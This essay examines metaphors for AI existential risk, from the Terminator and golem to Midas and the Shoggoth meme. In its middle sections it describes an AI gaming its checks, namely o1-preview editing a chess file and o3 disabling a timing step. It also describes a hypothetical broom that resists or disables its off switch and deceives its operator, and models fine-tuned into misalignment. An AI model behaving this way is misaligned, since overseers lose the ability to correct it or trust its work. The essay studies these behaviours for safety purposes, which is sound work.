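# Metaphors and imagery used to describe AI existential risk, and their ethics

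## What does a metaphor do when people talk about AI catastrophe?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some researchers count advanced AI among such risks, alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people on every side of the dispute compare it to something else, such as a golem, a demon, the Tower of Babel, the atomic bomb, or a killer robot from a film. The choice of comparison has practical consequences because each one suggests what went wrong and who should have stopped it.

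### The dispute about extinction

The case for alarm starts from the fact that developers train AI systems on data and feedback and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The wrong goal was harmless there, but it might not be in a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of this danger. It argues that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the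 wrong goals, and that building one would therefore be lethal. The remedy would be alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction with anything like present alignment methods, though they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the risk at 10% within twenty years and, in April 2024, at more than 50%.

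Others think this is mistaken or misdirected. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, answered that he worried more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight without panic. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the extinction scenario a story that the AI industry had imposed. The psychologist Steven Pinker published a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous, and Alexander (2026)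 replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the likelihood as uncertain and names three factors that would allow people to lose control: an AI system able to undermine that control, a propensity to use the ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

### Source, target and mapping

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. *Hunting for AI metaphors* (Nerlich, 2024) explains it as matching what people know, or think they know, about a source to a target. When somebody calls AI a demon, the demon is the source and AI is the target. The mapping is the features that the metaphor carries over, in this case that a demon is powerful, comes when summoned, and means harm.

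Speakers rarely spell out what a metaphor implies, so listeners fill it in from what they know about the source. Nerlich once described a book as "pop-tart philosophy" to a German friend who had never seen a pop-tart, and he had no idea what she meant. Such a failure is obvious to both people, but it is harder to notice when a listener fills in more than the speaker intended.

Metaphors are one way of framing an issue, which means presenting it so that some features and remedies stand out. In George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's famous example, retold in AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025), people commonly talk about an argument as a fight, which makes them confrontational. If they thought of it as a dance, they might deliberate more peacefully.

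An analogy is an explicit comparison from which somebody draws a conclusion. *analogy bank for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the form with cigarettes. AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do; governments regulate cigarettes; so governments should regulate AI. With A for AI, B for cigarettes and C for regulation, the argument runs:

B ⇒ C  
A ~ B  
∴ A ⇒ C

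The sign ~ means "sufficiently similar in the relevant ways", and the argument depends on that similarity. Cigarettes and AI differ in many respects, so somebody has to work out which features of cigarettes justify regulating them and then show that AI has those features too. A metaphor works the same way but leaves out the middle line, which states the similarity. Someone who calls AI a demon hints that nobody should summon it, but hasn't explicitly claimed that the two are alike in the relevant ways.

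### Fifty-five analogies for AI

How many such comparisons are in use? Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, collected 55 from expert, political and public debate, and did not claim to have them all. (He uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably, on the ground that people process both in similar ways.) He sorted them into five groups:

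- essence, or what AI is: a brain, an alien, a god;
- operation, or how it works: an evolutionary process, autocomplete on steroids;
- relation, or how people stand towards it: a tool, an animal, a slave, a child of the human mind;
- function, or what people use it for: an adviser, a judge, a weapon;
- impact, or its unintended effects: a pollutant, a driver of existential risk.

He listed each comparison beside what it emphasises to policymakers. Three of his rows show how much the emphasis can differ.

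| AI is like… | Group | What Maas lists as its emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary IT product | essence | business as usual; product safety rules; conventional regulation of the IT sector |
| nuclear weapons, a critical strategic asset | function | geopolitical impacts; development races between states; global proliferation |
| a god or a demon | essence | a force beyond human understanding or control |

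A government that accepts the product comparison can hand AI to its existing regulators. The nuclear comparison suggests diplomacy and treaties. The supernatural row is the only one without a policy. If a force is beyond human control, either nobody should summon it or nothing can be done about it, and the image doesn't help a government choose between those conclusions.

Maas also distinguishes five stages at which a metaphor can shape what happens to a technology. The first is invention. By one account, thinking of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. The second is academic study, where comparing software code to legal text led lawyers to examine code. The third is the political agenda. Campaigners helped the movements to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines by emphasizing the injuries these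 weapons cause, but similar appeals have been less effective against "killer robots".

At the fourth stage, officials weigh specific measures. If they think of AI as a product, they will turn to product safety law, which fails to address risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. The last stage is legislation and the courts. In lawsuits against the makers of image generators, a good deal of money depends on which comparison a judge finds more natural. Plaintiffs have called these programs collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some critics of that description instead compare the program to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that would put the training outside copyright law or make it fair use.

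These are mostly case histories, so it is hard to tell whether the metaphor caused the outcome. Investors, for example, may have liked electric cars for reasons unrelated to a phrase. For this reason, psychologists have also run experiments on metaphor.

### Three questions, tried on the Terminator

According to Maas, a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. He proposes a list of questions for judging metaphors, which for images of catastrophe reduce to three: what the image carries over from source to target, what it leaves out, and what it suggests people do.

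The Terminator films are a good first example because no other image comes up as often. In the story, an American defence computer called Skynet becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity, and survivors fight its armed robots. People who bring up the films when discussing AI usually mean a machine that outgrows its makers and turns on them, which is also what worried researchers have in mind. The trouble is that the films also bring to mind malice, robot bodies and a war.

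Experts complain most about the malice in killer-robot stories. The pseudonymous blogger skluug collected examples of their complaints in March 2022. The journalist Kelsey Piper had said that stories of robots with a deep loathing for humanity damaged work on AI risk, and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had grumbled about journalists who illustrate every article on the subject with a Terminator. Such experts usually describe a capable system that pursues some goal, perhaps one that it learned as badly as the coin-collector learned its own, and harms people because they are in the way, not because it hates them. Whatever the goal is, the system will get further with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared people to ants on land that an engineer, who has nothing against ants, is about to flood for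 a hydroelectric scheme.

But skluug went back to the scripts and found that they fit the experts' view. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, it fights back after its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet is acting out of self-preservation, not hatred, and skluug suspects that the critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which the machine villain gives a speech calling humanity a plague. This is a convincing defence of the scripts, but a weaker one of the image used in the press, because a metal skull with red eyes at the top of a news story appears without the dialogue and looks hateful.

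The robot bodies mislead in a plainer way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities that could matter for a loss of control, among them deception, persuasion, evading oversight and making copies of itself, and none of the seven requires arms or legs. Much also depends on where people put the system: whether it runs near power grids or financial systems, what it can reach over the internet, and whether it has permission to execute code or move money. Anyone on the lookout for metal soldiers is unlikely to ask about permissions. (Weapons do come into it, all the same. As skluug points out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano counts control of the military among the kinds of influence an AI system might seek.)

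The war is probably the part of the Terminator comparison that fits worst. In Terminator, humans and machines fight on roughly equal terms, and the machines never do anything very clever. There would be no film otherwise, as skluug says. A superintelligence, by definition, would out-plan any human resistance, so if this is the objection to the comparison, the feared outcome is "worse than Terminator".

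A viewer who takes the war in the Terminator films seriously will want better soldiers, or a rule against connecting computers to missiles. A viewer who sees catastrophe as a by-product will want work done before anybody switches the system on: checking what goals it has learned, limiting what it can access, or perhaps not building it. Terminator 2 comes close to this second view, since its heroes set out to destroy the research that will lead to Skynet. Tania Duarte of Better Images of AI, a project that offers alternative pictures, also objects, AIhub reports, that images of Terminators and glowing brains take responsibility away from the people who make the technology and leave the public frightened or confused.

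Using the image still has some merit. AI may become more powerful than people, and it may not share their goals. These two claims, which skluug regards as an adequate summary of the worry, also describe the plot. A speaker who denies the resemblance and then describes machines wiping out humanity will sound evasive. Fiction can also draw attention to a real danger. The philosopher Toby Ord credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to build support for asteroid defence, though they were not the only cause, since a real comet had recently struck Jupiter and received wide news coverage.

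### Whether to argue by metaphor at all

Some critics would drop the images altogether, or at least stop treating them as arguments. They point out that a comparison with wolves tells the listener nothing about how an actual AI system behaves, yet leaves a vivid picture that feels like knowledge. Speakers also pick whichever comparison suits them. They can liken training an AI to raising a wolf cub if they want to alarm an audience, or a guide-dog puppy if they want to reassure it, without giving a reason for choosing that animal. Most of these critics accept a comparison that helps to explain a point for which there are independent grounds, but they reject the step from "AI is like X" to "so AI will do Y". Nerlich shares part of the worry and quotes Dominik Lukes's warning that metaphors give only an illusion of understanding AI to people who don't know how it works.

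The standard reply is that nobody can talk about a new technology without comparing it to something. Nerlich herself concludes that metaphors are all anyone has for now, because so much about these systems is still opaque. The technical vocabulary is already full of them. "Learning" and "neural network" began as comparisons with living things, though hardly anyone hears them that way now. Plain definitions also frame the subject. Maas cites a finding that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which may tilt policy towards future threats.

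In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner adds that history offers very few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world. People reason from the example that comes to mind most easily, which in this case is a film. He is surprised that this doesn't happen more often. People also compare AI to many other things. Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and gathered more than 12,000 answers in a year, according to AIhub. No single comparison dominated. Even a forecaster who avoids imagery and just extends the current trend is comparing the future with the last few years.

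The reply is right that people will go on making comparisons, but that does not make a comparison proof. In the cigarette argument, only facts about AI can establish the line A ~ B. Similarly, a speaker who names Skynet tells the audience what to picture, but a reason to expect it would have to come from how developers train real systems, what goals those systems acquire, and whether anyone can still switch them off.

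## What do the golem, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas say about machines?

Many researchers who worry about AI prefer an older group of stories to the Terminator. In these stories, a servant or a wish causes ruin by delivering exactly what somebody asked for, whereas Skynet fights its makers. Soares (2017), who was then running MIRI, said in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* was a much better picture of the problem. People often mention the golem alongside the broom, though its history is rather different.

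### The golem

The oldest story of this kind takes up a few sentences of the Babylonian Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and lore from late antiquity (tractate Sanhedrin, 65b). In the translation printed as Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that a colleague made the man, and orders him back to dust. The next lines are about two other rabbis, who study a book of creation every Sabbath eve, produce a calf and eat it.

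Rava's man does no chores and harms nobody. The Aramaic calls him *gavra*, "a man", and the English version in Sefaria's *The Golem* adds the word "golem" as an explanation. Jewish mystics in medieval France and Germany wrote about making such beings, but the historian Gershom Scholem thought that they were performing a spiritual exercise. According to the summary of his view in Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems*, the mystic shaped a human form to contemplate God's creative power, and then let it dissolve.

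The golem became a dangerous servant in later stories. In 1674 a Christian writer, Christoph Arnold, reported a story that Polish Jews told about Rabbi Elijah of Chełm, who had made a golem to do housework. The word *emes*, "truth", on its forehead kept it alive, and erasing the first letter would leave *mes*, "dead". But the golem kept growing until the rabbi could no longer reach the letter. He told it to take off his boots, erased the letter when it bent down, and died under the falling clay. Jacob Emden wrote in 1748 that his ancestor Rabbi Elijah had feared the golem would destroy the universe.

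In the best-known version today, Rabbi Judah Loew, the Maharal, makes a golem in sixteenth-century Prague to protect the Jews from attack. One Friday he forgets to put it to rest for the Sabbath, it goes on a rampage, and he has to tear the name of God out of its mouth. Loew was a real scholar, but Lüdicke (2016), in *Legendary Prague*, writes that nobody attached the story to him until two hundred years after his death. Dekel and Gurley (2013), in *How the Golem Came to Prague*, trace how writers moved the tale to Prague between Jakob Grimm's short report of 1808 and Leopold Weisel's near-canonical text of 1847. The Seforim Blog's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* dates the evidence for Loew's golem to 1836. A supposed eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law appeared only in 1909, and scholars generally regard it as a hoax. Some Orthodox Jews still believe that Loew made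 a golem.

In these versions the golem grows too big to switch off, or its maker forgets to switch it off. It doesn't misread an order, although literal obedience does appear in other modern tellings. The golem is therefore a better image for losing control of a powerful system than for giving it badly worded goals. It has also come to stand for many other things, including cyborgs, atomic bombs and political movements, according to the Jewish Museum Berlin.

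Scholem applied the legend to a computer. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot built a successor to Israel's first computer, he suggested naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem One. Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* (2018) recounts the speech he gave on June 17, 1965. Scholem said the Prague golem needed the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet, while the computer needed only two symbols, zero and one, which he called progress. Electricity had also replaced the name of God as the source of power. He doubted that the Prague golem could correct its mistakes, and he congratulated the computer's makers because their golem seemed able to learn. He closed with a request to the computer and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

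### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Scholem was joking, at least in part, and he saw the computer's ability to learn as an advantage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already argued that learning was a source of danger. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) pointed to programs that could beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. If a machine can find strategies its maker didn't foresee, the maker may not understand what the machine is doing until it has finished.

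In 1960 Wiener used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice mainly to make a point about speed. The boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out and cannot make it stop. Even if the right spell was somewhere in the master's library, the boy might have drowned before he found it. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not learn in time that he should use it. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles because he did not stop production six months earlier.

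Wiener's other example is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then comes to tell them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The story doesn't involve a process that someone fails to stop. Wiener concluded that people who start a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

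Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener made this the theme of all the tales. Magic is literal-minded, he wrote, and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of learning machines, and he had nuclear war in mind. If a general trains a machine on war games to decide when to launch, it will pursue victory as the games define it, even if that exterminates its own side, unless somebody has written survival into the definition. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so nobody could check the definition against experience.

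Wiener did not think a safety device would be enough. Engineers can design a pump to empty harmlessly instead of exploding when it breaks, but only because they already know how pumps explode. He put only part of the blame on the wording of commands. He also harshly criticized "gadget worshipers", who admire the machine because it never talks back and because they can shift responsibility for a disastrous decision onto it.

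### Midas and the paperclips

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. (The daughter he turns into a statue comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's nineteenth-century retelling.) Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses the story to illustrate the general problem of giving a machine an objective that leaves out things people care about. Russell has also put the point mathematically, in a passage that Soares quotes. If the objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, since the objective doesn't penalize this. For Midas, *k* is one, the quantity of gold, and his ability to eat is among the variables left out.

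The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the modern fable in 2003. Somebody gives a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it converts the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The goal is trivial compared with Midas's wish, and Bostrom chose it to separate intelligence from wisdom, since a system could be extremely good at pursuing a worthless goal. The fable also adds instrumental convergence, which the older tales lack. The system would have reason to acquire resources and prevent interference because both would let it make more paperclips.

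Asking for less, as a factory manager would by ordering only a thousand paperclips, may not be enough to solve the problem. The sorcerer's apprentice wants only one full cauldron, but the broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full.

### The broom, with numbers

Soares took the example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Stanford lecture is the basis of MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Imagine that Mickey writes a program for the broom. The program gives each outcome a score, which economists call a utility:

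U(broom) = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The broom works out the expected score of each action open to it and takes one that scores about as high as it can find. A full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, so the expected score of an action is the chance that the cauldron will be full.

Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and is 99.9% sure that it is full. Some doubt always remains, since there might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If adding water would raise the probability to 99.99%, it would also raise the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. The gain is small, but the score has no penalty for pouring, so the broom pours. The same reasoning applies at 99.99%, and because the probability never quite reaches 100%, stopping never scores higher.

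Mickey's own score has many more entries. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, the slides for the talk, gives him −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 if someone dies, +0.2 if the result is funny, "and a whole lot more". If the extra water is certain to flood the workshop, and nobody laughs, the two scores look like this:

| | Stop now | Keep pouring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cauldron is full | 99.9% | 99.99% |
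| Broom's expected score | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Mickey's expected score | 0.999 | −9.0001 |

The extra certainty would be worth it to Mickey only if the risk of a flood were below 0.0009 ÷ 10, or about one in 11,000, while the broom would accept any risk of a flood.

Mickey could deduct points from the broom's score for the flood, but then he must also deduct points for the death and everything else he would mind. He could instead penalize effort. A penalty of 0.001 per bucket stops the broom in this case, because the next bucket would add only 0.0009 to its score. However, the penalty covers only the buckets this broom carries, so a second broom could pour without one.

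A more general penalty would subtract the broom's total impact on the world, whatever form it took. Yudkowsky's lecture describes two ways to measure this impact. One is to count how many things an action disturbs, which might work until the system learns some physics and finds that every movement disturbs everything else slightly through gravity. Every action then carries the same penalty, and subtracting the same number from 0.999 and 0.9999 still leaves the second higher. The other is to measure how much the world after the action differs from the world if the system had done nothing. A machine under that rule might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure he died when he would have anyway, to keep the death statistics unchanged. It might also trick people into believing that it had done nothing.

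In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom by chopping it up with an axe, but the splinters become new brooms. MIRI reads this as a sound strategy for the broom, because more brooms make a full cauldron more likely. The broom would have reason to resist being switched off even without a wish to survive, as long as it predicts that the cauldron is less likely to be full without it.

Mickey might include an off button in the broom's scoring, giving it 1 point for a full cauldron if the button hasn't been pressed and 1 point for shutting down safely if it has. The broom then has a reason to influence whether he presses it. If it is 99.9% sure it can fill the cauldron but 99.999% sure it can shut down safely, its expected score is higher with the button pressed, so it has a reason to trick Mickey into pressing it. If shutting down is the harder task, it has a reason to keep him away from the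 button.

The next repair is to make the two cases equal by adding a correction, θ, to the score for shutting down:

θ = best expected cauldron score − best expected shutdown score

Here θ is 0.999 − 0.99999, or −0.00099, and the broom's expected score is 0.999 whether or not the button is pressed. It no longer has any reason to press the button or to guard it. But if it disconnects the button, its best shutdown score falls to 0, the correction θ rises to 0.999, and the total is still 0.999, so the broom loses nothing by breaking its own off switch. In practice it would behave as if nobody would ever press the button. Soares wanted a system that lets its operators switch it off, doesn't try to influence whether they do, and keeps the switch in working order. In 2017 he knew of no way to get all three at once.

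Russell proposes changing the goal more deeply, by building a machine that is unsure what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask them, and to let them switch it off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood. This only helps while the machine remains unsure and interprets the evidence correctly.

Yudkowsky concedes in his lecture that arguing from a cartoon is a fallacy. His argument rests on the scoring rule, and the cartoon only makes it memorable. The rule depends on two strong assumptions, that the system maximizes its score and that extra effort carries no penalty.

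### Two cases from 2025

At least one real AI system has behaved like this. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's model o1-preview to win against a strong chess engine and gave it access to the computer running the game. In some games the model edited the file recording the position to put its own side ahead, and the engine resigned. Wiener had predicted that a game-playing machine would pursue nothing except victory according to the rules, but this model broke the rules to win.

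In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, described similar cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It asked another OpenAI model, o3, to write a faster version of a piece of code. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own work, and disabled the step the program needed to time the code properly.

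Both cases are good examples of following the letter of an instruction but not its purpose. They are closer to the monkey's paw than to the broom, though, because both models took a shortcut and did less work than their users wanted. Neither kept working to make success more certain after the task was done. The cases support Wiener's warning about badly specified goals, but they are not evidence for the endless pouring in Soares's example, which assumes that the system maximizes.

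### Where the stories mislead

In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira discovers that Rava's man is artificial by speaking to him and getting no answer. A chatbot would pass that test. The golem's dullness is also a misleading image for AI risk, because the feared system understands its overseers well enough to deceive them. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that people want a mechanical slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

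In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker found it absurd that a system could be brilliant enough to take over the world and yet blunder because it misunderstood a simple request. This is a strong argument against the literal-minded genie, and today's language models have made it stronger, since they are usually good at working out what people mean. But a system can understand a request without acting on it. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was in line with what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Soares makes the same distinction when he says that one can write a program that keeps searching for better ways to fill a cauldron, however clever it becomes.

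The stories also tend to include a rescue. In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer comes home and speaks the words that end the spell. A god lets Midas wash his gift away in a river, and the fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* flatters a murderous jinni back into its jar. Wiener noticed this and preferred "The Monkey's Paw" because it follows the idea to its end. The returning sorcerer fits the AI systems of 2025 reasonably well, since researchers caught the chess cheat and the timing trick and could change the tests. With a superintelligence, nobody could step in to undo a mistake, so the people building it would have to get it right themselves.

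The stories fit AI worst in how the goal is given. Midas says his wish aloud and Mickey writes down a score, and in both cases the goal is taken exactly as given. The comparison with wishes is fair when people give AI systems instructions in words. But developers produce the underlying system by training, and it may learn the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected humans strictly for passing on their genes. Humans came to value love, good food and fun, which went along with having descendants until people invented birth control.

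A careful wish would not have prevented that, because the wording was not at fault. If the danger lies in training, even a perfect request may produce a system that pursues a different goal and behaves well until its circumstances change. Thinking harder about what to ask for, the moral most readers take from Midas, is a remedy only if the danger lies in the wording. Soares therefore gives priority to methods for looking inside a system and checking which goal it has learned.

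## Why is AI pictured as a demon, a god or a monster?

Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice get into trouble through something they asked for. People who fear that training will produce a system with goals nobody chose need a different picture, and many have picked a being that was never human, such as a demon, a god or a tentacled monster. Moloch, an ancient god whom later writers turned into a demon, usually stands for the competition between AI companies rather than for a machine.

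### The demon and the pentagram

On October 24, 2014, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, took a question from the audience at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he guessed AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on such risks, has a fuller transcript. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," Musk said. He reminded the students of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and added that it doesn't work out.

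The image of a man summoning a demon describes AI's builders as well as AI. The man invites the danger in and trusts equipment that won't hold it. This fits the worry about alignment well, since developers may overrate their safeguards. The demon fits less well, because it exists and is wicked before the man summons it, so he can only choose whether to call it. AI developers make the system and shape what it pursues through training, however imperfectly, and alignment research would be pointless if they couldn't.

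Maas's *AI is Like…* lists no policy alongside the supernatural comparison, but when Musk compared AI to a demon, he also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. A year later he helped to found OpenAI, and he later started another AI company, xAI. This doesn't strictly contradict his warning, since someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still build it if he expects a more careless person to build it first.

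### God-like AI

Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, proposed the term "God-like AI" in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Hogarth (2023) argued that the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, did not convey the scale of what it described. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it. He said that no such system existed yet, but that one could make humanity obsolete or destroy it.

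A computer could meet all the conditions in this definition without being divine, and could still depend on chips, electricity and people to maintain it. The word "God" adds unlimited power and, to some readers, also suggests wisdom or goodness. Hogarth's essay also includes a more modest comparison by the Go champion Ke Jie, who said after losing to a DeepMind program in 2017 that it had become "like a god of Go", meaning that it was extraordinarily good at the game.

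Hogarth's argument is much more practical than his title. In 2021 he and a colleague had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI companies. These researchers made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI. He wanted governments to step in and pointed to the strict rules for research that makes viruses more dangerous. Hogarth was describing a shortage of staff and oversight, but a reader who took the title literally might conclude that nobody can regulate a god and miss that companies and governments could address the shortage.

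### The Shoggoth

Hogarth also used a picture of a Shoggoth, a tentacled monster, with a small smiley face attached to argue that alignment work so far was "mostly cosmetic". Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness* (written in 1931, published in 1936), by the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. In the story, explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of an extraterrestrial people, the Old Ones, who had bred Shoggoths as slaves. Shoggoths are masses of jelly, typically fifteen feet across, that grow eyes and limbs as they need them. The Old Ones controlled them by hypnotic suggestion until they developed minds of a sort and rebelled. The Old Ones won that war but kept using Shoggoths for labour. When the explorers arrive, Shoggoths are still living under the city and carving crude imitations of their masters' art.

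The Shoggoth's connection with AI began in June 2015, when somebody posted a computer-generated picture of a slug-like animal covered in eyes on Reddit, and a commenter asked whether the computer had created a Shoggoth. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (Goujon and Ricci, 2024) traces the image from there through 1,271 posts on Twitter, now X. The meme itself dates from December 30, 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face (Artificial Intelligence)* reproduces the exchange. One user wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and had modified it to be understandable. Another, @TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude drawing of two identical monsters, one labeled "GPT-3" and the other, with a smiley-face mask, labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF".

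Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In February 2023, the user @anthrupad made a more elaborate drawing that labelled the parts of the monster with the stages of training. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used it to explain training in a thread that got nearly 700,000 views.

The monster's body is pretraining. The developer gives the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts it to predict each next word (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). The penalty for each prediction is

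loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If p was 50%, the penalty is 0.69; if it was 1%, the penalty is 4.6. To keep the total low, the model has to become good at continuing every kind of text, including physics lectures, love letters and racist rants. The result, a base model, has no particular tendency to help anybody. It may continue a question with more questions.

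A human face on the monster stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should reply. The smiley is RLHF. People compare different answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. In the method that OpenAI published in 2022, the score for an answer was roughly

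score = predicted rating − β × departure

Here "departure" measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they were before this stage, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model may drift into odd text that happens to get high ratings. The penalty also gives the meme some technical support, because it discourages large changes.

People who share the drawing usually mean something stronger, that the later training changes only the surface and leaves something alien underneath. Part of the argument was that there was much less of this later training. The smiley was labelled "cherry on top", after a comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry. That argument has weakened as companies have put far more computing power into reinforcement learning.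 Lambert remarks in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a lecture from a course on these methods, that the meme is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands the models.

### Is the assistant only a mask?

Lambert asks whether later training conceals a stable agent that was already in the base model, selects one of the many characters the base model can play, or builds a default character in a system that has no single self.

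In *Simulators*, an essay written three months before the drawing, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a base model simulates whatever produced its training text, and that none of the characters it plays is its real identity. This gives reasons to doubt the hidden agent that the drawing suggests. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to the Shoggoth in January 2023, writing that punishing the model for playing bad characters leads it to play good ones, until it plays only the helpful assistant. A poster on the forum LessWrong then asked why anyone assumed there was a real Shoggoth, when there might be only more masks beneath the mask. The writer Gwern objected that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to be doing the acting. He is right that something must produce the text, but that doesn't show that it has aims of its own.

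Experiments since then have made the question less speculative. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a finished assistant, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model then sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would sabotage a user's program and played that character elsewhere, rather than letting a mask slip.

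Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a likely mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They looked for patterns of internal activity that changed after training of this kind. The most important pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misbehaving model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the assistant's normal behavior.

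These results support half of the meme. The assistant is easy to displace, and a company that alters a model for a narrow purpose may get much worse behaviour than it expected. But the character that replaced the assistant was a familiar kind of human villain, drawn from human writing, rather than an incomprehensible alien.

Other work suggests that the assistant is more than a mask. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of several models as they played many characters. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The same dimension already existed in base models, where it was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. So the later training draws on something the model learned in pretraining. But that training only loosely keeps the model in the assistant role, since conversations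 with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, tended to pull it away and sometimes led to harmful replies.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that one can predict much of what an AI assistant does by asking what its character would do, as with a person in a novel. They leave open whether the network also has aims beyond the character's, and describe the masked Shoggoth as the extreme version of that possibility.

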